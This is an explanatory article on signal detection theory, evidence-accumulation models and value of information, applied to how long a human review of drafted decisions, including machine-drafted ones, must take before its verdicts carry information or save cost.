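# Speed-accuracy tradeoffs and the minimum time a review needs to add information

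## What a review is and what it means for it to add information

A review is a check that a person makes on a decision, image, file or argument before it takes effect. For example, a supervisor signs a benefit decision that a clerk has drafted, or a second radiologist looks over a scan that a colleague has already read. Most organisations would like reviews to take less time, but psychologists find a speed-accuracy tradeoff in a very wide range of timed tasks, meaning that people tend to make more mistakes when they answer sooner. If the time is cut far enough, the reviewer's verdict no longer depends on whether the item is right, so the review adds no information.

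Finding that point requires a measure of a verdict's value. The usual one comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and instruments decide from noisy evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that psychologists can apply it wherever someone has to tell two types of stimulus apart. For a reviewer, the two types are wrong items and right items.

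### One reviewer and one queue

For example, a single reviewer might have a queue of 1,000 drafted decisions, 50 of which are wrong. The error base rate, meaning the share of items that are wrong before review, is then 5%. The reviewer either approves each decision or objects to it as wrong, so each check has four possible outcomes: objecting to a wrong decision (a hit), approving a wrong decision (a miss), objecting to a right decision (a false alarm), or approving a right decision.

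Two proportions describe how a reviewer judges right and wrong items. The hit rate is the share of wrong items the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right items the reviewer objects to. Suppose the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

| | Decision is wrong | Decision is right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Reviewer approves | 20 | 855 | 875 |
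| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer raises 125 objections, of which 30 (24%) are justified. The review lowers the share of wrong decisions from 5% in the original queue to 2.3% (20 of 875) among those approved. The reviewer still looks poor to the people who drafted the decisions, because about three in four objections are mistaken. This happens because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more mistaken objections than a good hit rate produces justified ones.

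The reviewer approves 87.5% of the items, which is the agreement rate. Correct verdicts, meaning hits plus proper approvals, make up 88.5%. A colleague who approved all 1,000 decisions without reading them would be correct on 95%. So when errors are rare, counting correct verdicts can rank a review that adds no information above one that does.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory avoids this by splitting performance into two parts. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, which can be placed on a single scale. Wrong items look worse on average, but the impressions are noisy, so some right items look worse than some wrong ones. In the standard version, the impressions of right items and of wrong items form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

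Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It expresses how well the reviewer tells wrong items from right ones, whatever his or her readiness to object. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reviewer objects, in other words how much evidence of error he or she demands. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to recover the distance:

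d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. For the reference reviewer, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell wrong items from right ones.

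The same figures give the criterion, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for right decisions. This reviewer objects only to items that look worse than that. Textbooks usually measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves, using the formula c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Here c is 0.51, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards approval.

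A reviewer who starts to demand less evidence catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but d′ doesn't change. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, is the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. For a reviewer who only guesses, the ROC is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The better the reviewer, the closer the curve bends towards the corner with a 100% hit rate and no false alarms. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item looks worse to the reviewer than a randomly chosen right one. It is about 86% for the reference reviewer, compared with 50% for guessing.

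Alarm designers deliberately move along such a curve when they change an alert's threshold. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while an imperfect automatic alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the two-state alert fired for 36 of 46 real conflicts (78%) and 10 of 34 harmless passes (29%). In another, the researchers lowered the threshold, and the alert fired for 42 of 46 conflicts (91%) and 16 of 34 harmless passes (47%). The hit rate and false-alarm rate both rose, but d′ hardly changed, from about 1.3 to about 1.4.

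People's criteria shift in the same way, without anyone adjusting them. In *Indices of Discrimination Accuracy*, Swets (1986) warns that the criterion differs between people and drifts within one person over time, and that it will distort a measure of accuracy unless the investigator isolates it. The agreement rate is highly vulnerable to this distortion, as an example with five imaginary reviewers of the same queue shows.

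| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Agreement rate | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 87.5% | 24% |
| Same sensitivity, demands more evidence | 21% | 1% | 1.5 | 98% | 53% |
| Same sensitivity, demands less evidence | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 57.5% | 11% |
| Objects at random to 12.5% of items | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 87.5% | 5% |
| Objects at random to 3% of items | 3% | 3% | 0 | 97% | 5% |

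Three people who are equally good at telling right from wrong have agreement rates ranging from 57.5% to 98%, and two reviewers with the same 87.5% rate are otherwise different. So an agreement rate on its own is weak evidence that a review has collapsed.

The formula fails when a reviewer never objects to anything, because both rates are zero and z has no finite value. This matters when errors are rare. The common repair is to count half an objection in each group instead of none. With 50 wrong items and 950 right ones, the rates become 1% and 0.05%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 even if the reviewer opened no files. That value comes entirely from the unequal sizes of the two groups. Anyone who reports a d′ for a reviewer with almost no objections should also give the raw counts.

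### When a verdict adds information

A review adds information if its verdict changes the odds that the item is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this change. It is how many times likelier a verdict is when the item is wrong than when it is right. In the reference case, the ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, for an objection and 40% divided by 90%, or 0.44, for an approval. Multiplying the odds before the review by this ratio gives the odds after it. Before review, the odds that an item in the queue is wrong are 1 to 19. An objection raises them to 6 to 19, which is the 24% in the first table, and an approval lowers them to 0.44 to 19, which is the 2.3%.

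Now take the reviewer who objects at random to 3% of items. The likelihood ratio is 3% over 3%, exactly 1, for objections and for approvals alike. Some 30 decisions go back to their authors, of which one or two will be wrong, the same proportion as in the pile that went through. This review costs money, leaves a paper trail and even produces a few corrections, but nobody who reads the verdicts learns anything about any decision. The requirement comes down to a hit rate that differs from the false-alarm rate. (A reviewer who objected more often to right items than to wrong ones would pass as well, provided that someone noticed and read the verdicts backwards.)

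The more a verdict reduces uncertainty, the more information it adds. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before review, there are about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether each decision in the queue is wrong. The reference reviewer's verdict removes 0.05 bits on average, roughly a sixth of that uncertainty.

At the reference reviewer's criterion, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2, which means a wrong decision is that many times as likely as a right one to give the reviewer that impression. Given the 5% base rate of wrong decisions, an item at the criterion has about a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer objects to any item with at least that chance. Whether 10% is a sensible threshold depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms.

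All of this assumes that someone can say which items were wrong. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that signal detection theory sorts every state of the world into one of two categories that do not overlap. A mistyped date fits this scheme, but an argument that overstates its conclusion fits less well. The paper proposes a version of the theory in which an item can belong to a category by degrees. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) raises the same difficulty for unfair outputs, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits. Two auditors with different standards would compute different hit rates from the same verdicts.

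### Where the theory came from, and its use on people who watch machines

According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed signal detection theory in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal signal detector, and Spike Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended them into a general theory of how people detect and discriminate sights and sounds. Their book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the standard text.

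Papers that apply it to people who supervise machines usually cite Sorkin and Woods (1985), *Systems with Human Monitors*, as the origin. Sorkin and Woods considered flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person confirms or dismisses it. They modelled the person and machine as one detection system. Designers normally set the machine's threshold for the best balance of hits and false alarms from the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair.

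Wickens and Colcombe credit Pollack and Madans (1964) with the earliest study of such teams and Sorkin and Woods with the first detailed analysis. Between those two studies, *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) tested the theory on factory inspectors, whose job is similar to that of a reviewer with a queue.

Sorkin and Woods refine the test of added information. In their model, the person and the machine watch noisy channels that are partly correlated, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a program flags some decisions in amber and the reviewer objects to exactly those. Measured against the truth, the reviewer's d′ equals the program's, which may be high, but anyone who has seen the flags learns nothing from the reviewer's verdicts. To add information, a review therefore has to change the odds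 given everything else already known, including the machine's opinion.

### Three questions about time

d′ measures how well a reviewer did, but not how long the review took. *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks* (Gai and Curry, 1976) was an early attempt to include time. It describes an observer who keeps adding up the difference between what an instrument shows and what it should show, and who decides once there is enough evidence. The question "how long does a review need?" combines three questions whose answers can differ widely.

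The minimum informative time is the shortest review time at which the reviewer's sensitivity rises above zero, so that the verdict begins to carry information. It depends on the reviewer, the item and the kind of error, since a missing signature takes less time to notice than a faulty inference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and lists insufficient presentation time among the things that impede noticing. If the document that exposes an error is not in the file, more time does not help, and the minimum informative time for that error is infinite. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people validated information that an AI system had extracted, and both the briefing beforehand and the design of the display changed how well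 they detected errors.

The minimum useful time is the shortest review time at which acting on the verdict lowers expected cost, including the cost of the reviewer's time. A verdict that barely shifts the odds carries information, but acting on it may still raise expected cost, because each false alarm makes someone revisit a correct decision. The minimum useful time depends on the base rate of errors and the cost of mistakes, neither of which enters d′, and sometimes no such time exists. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts. With its example costs, no check of any length is worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of the drafts are wrong.

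A regulator or a hospital may instead want to know how long a reviewer needs to catch a required share of the errors. Lijo borrows a formula from the wartime theory of searching for ships and submarines, in which the chance of having found an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, a hit rate of 60% takes 4.6 minutes, 90% takes 11.5 and 99% takes 23. The formula favors quick checks because it assumes that the reviewer can find errors from the first instant. A reviewer who needed two minutes to open the file and get oriented would have a minimum informative time of two minutes and would reach 90% after 13.5.

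The formula also leaves out false alarms, and unless those are limited, a required hit rate implies no minimum review time. The reference reviewer can raise the hit rate from 60% to 90% without spending more time per item by demanding less evidence before objecting. The false-alarm rate then rises to 40%, and only 45 of the 425 objections are justified. Catching 90% of the errors while keeping the false-alarm rate at 10% requires a d′ of about 2.6 instead of 1.5. Changing the criterion doesn't raise d′, so the reviewer needs better evidence or more time to take it in.

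## Models of how accuracy grows with decision time

Extra time can move a reviewer to a better ROC curve, whereas changing the criterion only moves the reviewer along the same curve. The usual explanation for this improvement is evidence accumulation, in which the reviewer adds up many small, unreliable hints about whether the item is wrong and decides when the total reaches a bound or time runs out. The longer the reviewer gathers hints, the more their noise averages out.

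### Wald's sequential test

Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the idea to Abraham Wald and Alan Turing, who worked on it independently in the 1940s. An inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods needs time and effort to open each unit, so he wants to open as few as possible while keeping mistakes to an acceptable rate. Wald's solution was the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the odds after each piece of evidence and stops as soon as they favor one decision strongly enough.

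Suppose a reviewer reads a drafted decision line by line, and each line looks odd 40% of the time if the decision is wrong and 20% of the time if it is right. An odd line doubles the odds that the decision is wrong (40% over 20%), and a clean line, one that looks fine, multiplies them by 0.75 (60% over 80%). The reviewer starts from even odds and stops at 9 to 1 either way, which is 90% confidence. Four odd lines in a row are enough for an objection and eight clean lines in a row are enough for an approval, but reaching either verdict takes more lines when odd and clean ones are mixed.

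Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. In natural logarithms, each odd line adds 0.69 to the running total and each clean line subtracts 0.29. The total moves up and down, drifting on average towards the correct decision, until it reaches a bound. Wald and Wolfowitz showed in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average, as Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) explain in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*.

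In 1958, Becker showed people a series of cards with letters on them and let them see as many as they wanted before saying which of several mixtures the cards came from. According to Heitz, their choices roughly matched Wald's predictions. In 1960, Stone used Wald's mathematics to model quick perceptual choices, where the samples are moments of activity in the nervous system that nobody can see.

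### The diffusion model

Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, published in 1978, describes evidence that arrives in a continuous stream. The running total x starts at zero and changes from instant to instant according to

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds towards the correct answer. The noise s scales the random jolts dW, which have mean zero and variance dt. The decision ends when the evidence reaches one of two bounds, +z or −z, which correspond to the two verdicts. Reaching the wrong bound produces an error. Modellers add a separate non-decision time for taking in the item and making the response.

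Lecture slides from Princeton University give the resulting error rate and mean decision time:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2vz/s²))

mean decision time = (z/v) · tanh(vz/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so with high bounds the mean time is close to z/v, the distance divided by the speed. Modellers often set s to 1, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains, so v becomes a signal-to-noise ratio. The table also sets v to 1, which makes the unit of time arbitrary.

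| Bound z | Error rate | Mean decision time | Fixed viewing time for the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 | 4.40 |

Each further gain in accuracy takes more time. Raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.53 units of time and reduces the error rate by 15 percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 1.17 units and reduces the error rate by only 10 points.

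The last column is for someone who must look for a set time and then answer according to which side the total is on. They need roughly twice as long to reach the same accuracy, because they spend as much time on clear cases as on doubtful ones. Requiring every file to stay open for 60 seconds therefore produces less accuracy than letting reviewers divide their time as they choose, with an average of 60 seconds per file, provided they stop once they have enough evidence.

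Harder items have a lower drift. If v falls to 0.5 while the bound stays at 1, the error rate rises from 12% to 27% and the mean time from 0.76 to 0.92. Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014), in *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, therefore define the tradeoff only for a given level of difficulty. If a reviewer's slowest verdicts in a log are the least accurate, the reason may simply be that hard files take longer. Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, point out that learning raises the drift, so a practised reviewer can be both faster and more accurate than a novice.

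Bogacz and colleagues also prove that one setting of the bounds maximises the number of correct answers per unit of time. According to *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014), when both answers are equally likely, the best strategy spends the most time on items of middling difficulty, where accuracy is about 80%. It spends little time on easy items, and little or none on items that contain no evidence. In experiments the paper cites, people at first took longer than the best strategy would, but the excess shrank with practice.

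### Fast guesses and the speed-accuracy function

In 1966, Ollman proposed a simpler explanation for the tradeoff, in which people either guess without looking or look properly, and hurrying only makes them guess more often. A reviewer who averages 30 seconds per file might read every file for 30 seconds, or might read one in four for two minutes and approve the rest without reading them. In the second case, three-quarters of the approvals carry no information.

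Early results supported the idea that people respond faster by guessing more often. In 1971, Yellott tested people on an easy colour discrimination and estimated how long their guesses and their proper answers took. Both times stayed constant whatever the deadline. Swensson then gave people a harder task, judging which of two tilted rectangles was longer. Even after he excluded the trials that looked like guesses, accuracy still varied with response time. Heitz concludes that people do guess, but that guessing cannot explain the whole tradeoff.

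In 1973, Reed tested the proposal with what psychologists now call the response-signal method. He made people hold their answer until the stimulus disappeared, at a moment they could not predict. Waiting for this signal ruled out fast guesses. When the signal came early, people had to answer from partial evidence, and accuracy still rose with time.

By repeating the procedure with many different delays and computing d′ at each, an experimenter can trace the speed-accuracy function. Psychologists commonly fit it with a curve that Heitz calls an exponential approach to a limit, citing Wickelgren (1977) among others:

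d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−(t − δ)/τ)) for t above δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that

The intercept δ is the processing time a person needs before their answers are better than chance. For a reviewer, this is the minimum informative time. The asymptote λ is the sensitivity the person approaches with unlimited time. The time constant τ describes how quickly sensitivity rises after the intercept. Sensitivity reaches 63% of λ after one τ and 95% after three.

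A hypothetical reviewer has δ = 20 seconds, τ = 60 seconds and λ = 3. In the first 20 seconds, the verdicts contain no information. Sensitivity reaches 1.5, that of the reference reviewer, after 62 seconds. It reaches 2.6, enough to catch 90% of the errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, after about 141 seconds. This reviewer could not meet a standard of d′ = 3.5 however long the review lasted. Lijo's search formula has the same shape but applies to the hit rate, with no intercept and a limit of 100%.

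In the simplest diffusion model, without bounds, d′ after time t is 2v√t/s, which grows without limit, so the model does not explain why the curve levels off. Ratcliff's full 1978 model does, because it also lets the drift vary from item to item. If the drift varies with standard deviation η, d′ can never exceed 2v/η, because some wrong items look right no matter how long anyone studies them, and only different evidence would help with those.

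Separating the three parameters can change the explanation for poor performance. Heitz describes a 2007 study in which he and Engle compared people with high and low working memory capacity. Participants had to name a letter flanked by distracting letters, under deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. When the distractors pointed to the wrong answer, both groups began at about chance and appeared to reach the same final accuracy, but the low-capacity group got there more slowly. A test that allowed very little time or plenty of it would have shown no difference between the groups. Alcohol also flattens the curve of accuracy against time, and more so at larger doses.

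When the signal comes late in this method, people may have already decided and be holding back their answer. The method also takes many trials, especially near the intercept, where d′ is tiny. Distinguishing a d′ of 0.1 from zero by two standard errors takes about 1,250 wrong items and as many right ones. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a few dozen planted errors can show that they have passed the minimum informative time, but cannot locate that time precisely.

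### Deciding before a deadline

A reviewer has reason to accept weaker evidence as a deadline approaches. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best policy for someone penalized for every wrong answer, every unit of delay and missing the deadline. They proved that the bounds should move towards each other over time and eventually meet. One more sample is worth the wait only for someone who is still nearly undecided. Uncertainty about the deadline's timing brings the bounds together sooner. The theory predicts that late answers will be less accurate than early ones, even when the items are equally difficult.

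A related proposal keeps the bound fixed and adds an urgency signal, which grows with time regardless of the evidence. The most extreme version is the urgency-gating model of Cisek and colleagues. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* explains that this model hardly accumulates evidence. It keeps only recent input, with a time constant of less than a quarter of a second, and multiplies it by the urgency signal. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes some physiological support for urgency, from recordings that Hanks and colleagues made in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Part of the neural activity rose for both possible answers regardless of the evidence, and it rose more steeply under time pressure.

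Researchers disagree about whether people lower their bounds during a decision. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, Murphy and colleagues asked 21 people to judge moving dots, sometimes at their own pace and sometimes with a 1.4-second deadline and a heavy penalty for missing it. The deadline cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. The team concluded that people required less evidence as the deadline approached.

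Karşılar and colleagues tested Frazier and Yu's predictions more directly, with deadlines of 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, and found little support for them. Accuracy fell only slightly in the slower responses and stayed well above chance near the deadline. A diffusion model with constant bounds explained the decline. But the test was weak, because participants typically answered after about half a second, and only four of the ten gave enough answers just before the longer deadline to be included in that part of the analysis. Even in the researchers' simulations of falling bounds, accuracy never dropped to chance.

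Hawkins and colleagues compared the two accounts on a larger scale in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015). They fitted models with fixed and falling bounds to data from humans and other primates in three kinds of task. Overall, the evidence favoured fixed bounds, although the result seemed to depend on details such as how much the subjects had practised. The dispute continues. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* reports that falling bounds captured people's behaviour when they chose between options by value under a deadline.

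Both accounts predict less accurate answers under a tight deadline, because a reviewer can set even fixed bounds low at the outset. If the bounds fall during a review, the verdicts reached just before the deadline are the least reliable, whereas if the reviewer lowers them in advance, accuracy falls across the whole queue, including on files that took only a moment. According to *The samplr package*, analyses with the diffusion model attribute the tradeoff mainly to the distance between the bounds, but also to changes in non-decision time and drift.

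### Trust in a machine as a head start

The description so far assumes that the running total starts midway between the bounds. When a person already expects one answer, the total starts closer to that answer's bound. *Duration discrimination* describes this shift as a bias that exists before any evidence arrives. A recommendation from a machine with a good record can shift a reviewer's starting point toward approval in the same way.

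Suppose a machine drafted the 1,000 decisions in the reference queue, and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who knows the error rate starts out 95% sure that any given draft is right. That is odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of ln 19 = 2.94. If the reviewer stops at 90% confidence, the approval bound is at odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20. The starting log-odds are already above the bound, so the reviewer approves every draft in the queue at time zero, without reading it.

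Default approval follows from applying the stopping rule correctly. In Frazier and Yu's model, the decision-maker stops as soon as continuing would lead to a greater expected loss than stopping. The rule applies from the first moment, so someone whose initial belief already lies outside the bounds decides without collecting any evidence.

The next table shows what happens in the diffusion model, with v = s = 1, when the reviewer demands more confidence. The reviewer requires the same confidence for an objection as for an approval.

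| Confidence at which the reviewer stops | Mean decision time | Hit rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 96% | 0.14 | 21% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 0.93 | 81% | 95.9% |
| 99.9% | 2.12 | 98% | 95.1% |

The hit rate rises from zero to 98%, while the agreement rate falls by only about five percentage points. Because of the head start, an objection also takes much more net evidence than an approval. With a 99% requirement, the approval bound is 1.65 log-odds from the starting point and the objection bound is 7.54, more than four times as far.

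Approving an item without looking is rational if the 95% is accurate for that item and the errors that further checking would prevent matter less than the time it would take. In this example, requiring 99% confidence takes 0.93 units of time per draft and cuts wrong verdicts from 5% to 1%. This is better than approving everything unread only if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than about 23 units of the reviewer's time.

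This can fail because the 95% is an average. If the machine is right 99% of the time on routine claims and 70% on unusual ones, a reviewer who recognises an unusual claim should start at log-odds of 0.85, well short of the 90% bound, and read the file. A reviewer who applies the average to every claim will skip the files for unusual claims, which most need reading.

The belief can also go out of date. If a change in the incoming cases lowers the machine's accuracy to 80%, a reviewer who approves at time zero sees no sign of it. Now 20% of approved drafts are wrong, but the reviewer remains 95% confident until there is outside evidence, such as a complaint or an audit. A reviewer who required 99% confidence would still catch 81% of the errors despite starting from the same outdated belief, and the rise in objections would show that something had changed.

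The reviewer may also weigh time against errors differently from the organisation. Someone who has to clear a queue by five o'clock and never hears about the errors that got through has good reason to stop at 90% accuracy, while the people affected by those errors might want 99.9%. Approving without reading adds no information, even when it is the best choice for everyone, so an organisation that treats such an approval as a second opinion is counting the machine's output twice.

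Deadlines make the effect of a head start worse. The reference reviewer objects to any item with at least a 10% chance of being wrong, so as time runs out, both bounds should converge on 90% confidence that the draft is right. A reviewer who has found no evidence either way is still at 95%, which is above that threshold and favors approval. So a reviewer who runs out of time on a trusted machine's draft will tend to approve it, and most of the resulting mistakes will be missed errors.

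Verdicts and response times may not show why a reviewer approves so easily. In the diffusion model, only the distances from the starting point to the two bounds affect behaviour, so great trust in the machine looks the same as a habit of requiring little evidence to approve and a lot to object. Bogacz, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2010), in *The neural basis of the speed–accuracy tradeoff*, describe a similar ambiguity in hurried decisions. In most models, raising the starting level of all the accumulators has exactly the same effect on behaviour as lowering their thresholds. They suggest measuring neural activity to tell the two apart. To distinguish trust from habit, an organisation could more easily ask its reviewers how often they think the machine is wrong.

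### Decisions that take longer than a second or two

Researchers have tested these models mostly on simple choices. Typical perceptual decisions take several hundred milliseconds, according to Standage and colleagues. Besides moving dots, the choices studied include ones about consumer goods, memories and eyewitness testimony, according to Hawkins and colleagues. In a more realistic example, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. The bounds fall as the car gets closer, so the time pressure comes from something the driver can see. Drivers still have only seconds before the gap in traffic closes, whereas a reviewer may need minutes.

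Karşılar and colleagues suggest that their participants' decisions were too short for anyone to adjust the bounds partway through. A reviewer with ten minutes and a clock has time to lower them. Evidence for fixed bounds in half-second choices is therefore poor evidence that people keep their standards constant through a long review.

The assumption that each moment brings fresh evidence is also less plausible for longer judgments. Standage and colleagues note that the benefit of adding up evidence depends on how long the noise stays correlated. If each sample has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, a long series carries only about as much information as a third as many independent samples. A reviewer who rereads the same paragraph with the same misunderstanding may gain less than that. *The samplr package* describes a model in which people draw correlated rather than independent samples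 from a distribution in their heads.

The evidence in a file is also unevenly distributed. The diffusion model has a constant drift within each decision, but a reviewer may read nine pages without learning anything and then find a wrong date of birth on the tenth. For that error, sensitivity stays at zero until the reviewer reaches page ten and then jumps.

When a queue contains several kinds of error, each kind has its own minimum informative time. Suppose half of the errors are missing signatures, which a reviewer can notice within five seconds, and half are faulty calculations, which take at least three minutes to redo. Sensitivity for the whole queue rises above zero at five seconds, but sensitivity for the calculations stays at zero until three minutes. The minimum informative time measured on the whole queue therefore applies only to the errors that are quickest to detect.

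## Calculating when a quick check is worth making

Decision theorists measure a check by its value of information, which is the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966) with the example of a building firm that is bidding for a contract and could pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The most the firm should pay is the difference between its expected profit with and without that knowledge. If the firm would make the same bid whatever the spy reported, the report is worth nothing. A review's verdict can likewise carry information and still be worth nothing to the organisation that receives it. For someone who is neutral about risk, the usual measure is the expected gain in money, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. For a review, the gain can also be measured in wrong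 outcomes avoided or minutes of work saved.

A review has value only if some verdict would change what happens to the item. In the reference queue, 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and an objection raises the chance that a decision is wrong from 5% to 24%. Suppose objections are final, so objecting to a right decision produces a wrong outcome, and both kinds of wrong outcome do equal harm. A decision with a 24% chance of being wrong is then still better left alone. A manager free to ignore the reviewer would ignore every objection, so the review would be worth nothing, even though its verdicts remove a sixth of the uncertainty.

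If the manager has to act on the objections, the review prevents 30 wrong outcomes but creates 95, so the total rises from 50 to 115. In standard decision theory, information never has negative value because the recipient can ignore it, but here the manager can't ignore the objections.

A review of this queue can also do no more than prevent all 50 wrong outcomes, which would take a reviewer who is always correct. *Value of Information*, a set of lecture slides by Gross for engineering students, compares such an expert to a clairvoyant.

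### The best criterion

The reference reviewer does harm here by objecting too readily. The best criterion follows from comparing the expected cost of each verdict. Let M be the cost of a missed error, F the cost of a false objection, and p the chance that the item is wrong, given how it looks to the reviewer. Approving costs pM on average and objecting costs (1 − p)F, so objecting is cheaper when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed F/M. Those odds are the odds before the review, q/(1 − q), where q is the error base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's impression. The reviewer should therefore object when

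likelihood ratio > (1 − q)/q × F/M

If 5% of decisions are wrong, and missed errors and false objections are equally harmful, an objection is justified only when an item looks at least 19 times as typical of wrong decisions as of right ones. The reference reviewer objects at a ratio of 2.2, which would be the best threshold if a missed error were about 8.6 times as harmful as a false objection.

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the corresponding criterion on the scale of impressions for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible. Measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, it is the logarithm of the odds against an error, divided by d′. For the reference reviewer that is 1.92, far above the actual criterion of 0.51. Maniscalco and colleagues also stress that a criterion is optimal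 only for a stated goal. An observer who earns far more for one correct answer than for the other may do best to favour that answer, even when it is less often correct.

The next table applies the rule to the reference queue, using invented inputs rather than measurements. The last column compares the review with approving everything unread.

| Cost of a missed error, in false objections | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement rate | Cut in expected cost |
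|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 12% | 0.4% | 99.0% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46% | 5% | 93% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 20% | 3% | 96% | 8% |
| 19 | 1.5 | 78% | 22% | 75% | 56% |
| 19 | 1.0 | 69% | 31% | 67% | 38% |

If a missed error and a false objection are equally bad, the reference reviewer should approve 99% of the queue, catching only about 6 of the 50 errors and raising three or four false objections. An auditor who saw only the agreement rate might suspect that nobody was reading the files, even though the reviewer was making the best possible use of a real ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones.

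A d′ of 1 is roughly what experts achieve when they see an image for a fraction of a second. At that level, the review is almost worthless if the two mistakes are equally bad, preventing one wrong outcome in about 11,000 files. But it cuts expected loss by 38% when a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false objection. With that ratio, approving everything and objecting to everything have the same expected loss, so even slight evidence is enough to change the decision.

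A single cost ratio is a simplification. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, observe that economists have mostly studied choices with uncertain payoffs and clearly labelled options, while signal detection researchers have mostly studied ambiguous signals and ignored variation in payoffs. A doctor who recommends a biopsy faces both problems, because the signs of disease are ambiguous and the outcome of the biopsy is harder to predict for some patients than others. A reviewer who sees that one file has higher stakes than the rest should object to it on weaker evidence.

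The table also shows the longest a review can usefully take. Suppose every wrong outcome, of either kind, wastes 600 minutes of work. At best, a review with a d′ of 1.5 then saves 1.7 minutes per file, so it wastes time if it takes longer than that. A d′ of 1 saves about three seconds per file. The hypothetical reviewer from the previous section, whose sensitivity rises above zero after 20 seconds, would need about 58 seconds per file to save as much time as the review takes. The minimum useful time is then almost three times the minimum informative time.

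### When an objection only triggers a second look

In many organisations an objection only sends the item to another person. A mistaken objection then wastes that person's time but doesn't turn a right decision into a wrong one. Because mistaken objections do less harm in this case, the first reviewer should object on weaker evidence.

Suppose an error takes 600 minutes to fix if it gets through and 10 minutes if it is caught, and that a second look takes an hour and always shows whether there is an error. Each error caught saves 590 minutes, so a second look saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 60/590, or about 10%, which is the threshold the reference reviewer already uses. Giving the 125 objections a second look takes 7,500 minutes, and catching the 30 errors among them saves 17,700. The net saving is about 10 minutes for each of the 1,000 files, so the first review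 is worth making if it takes less than that per file. Giving all 1,000 files a second look would take 60,000 minutes and save 29,500.

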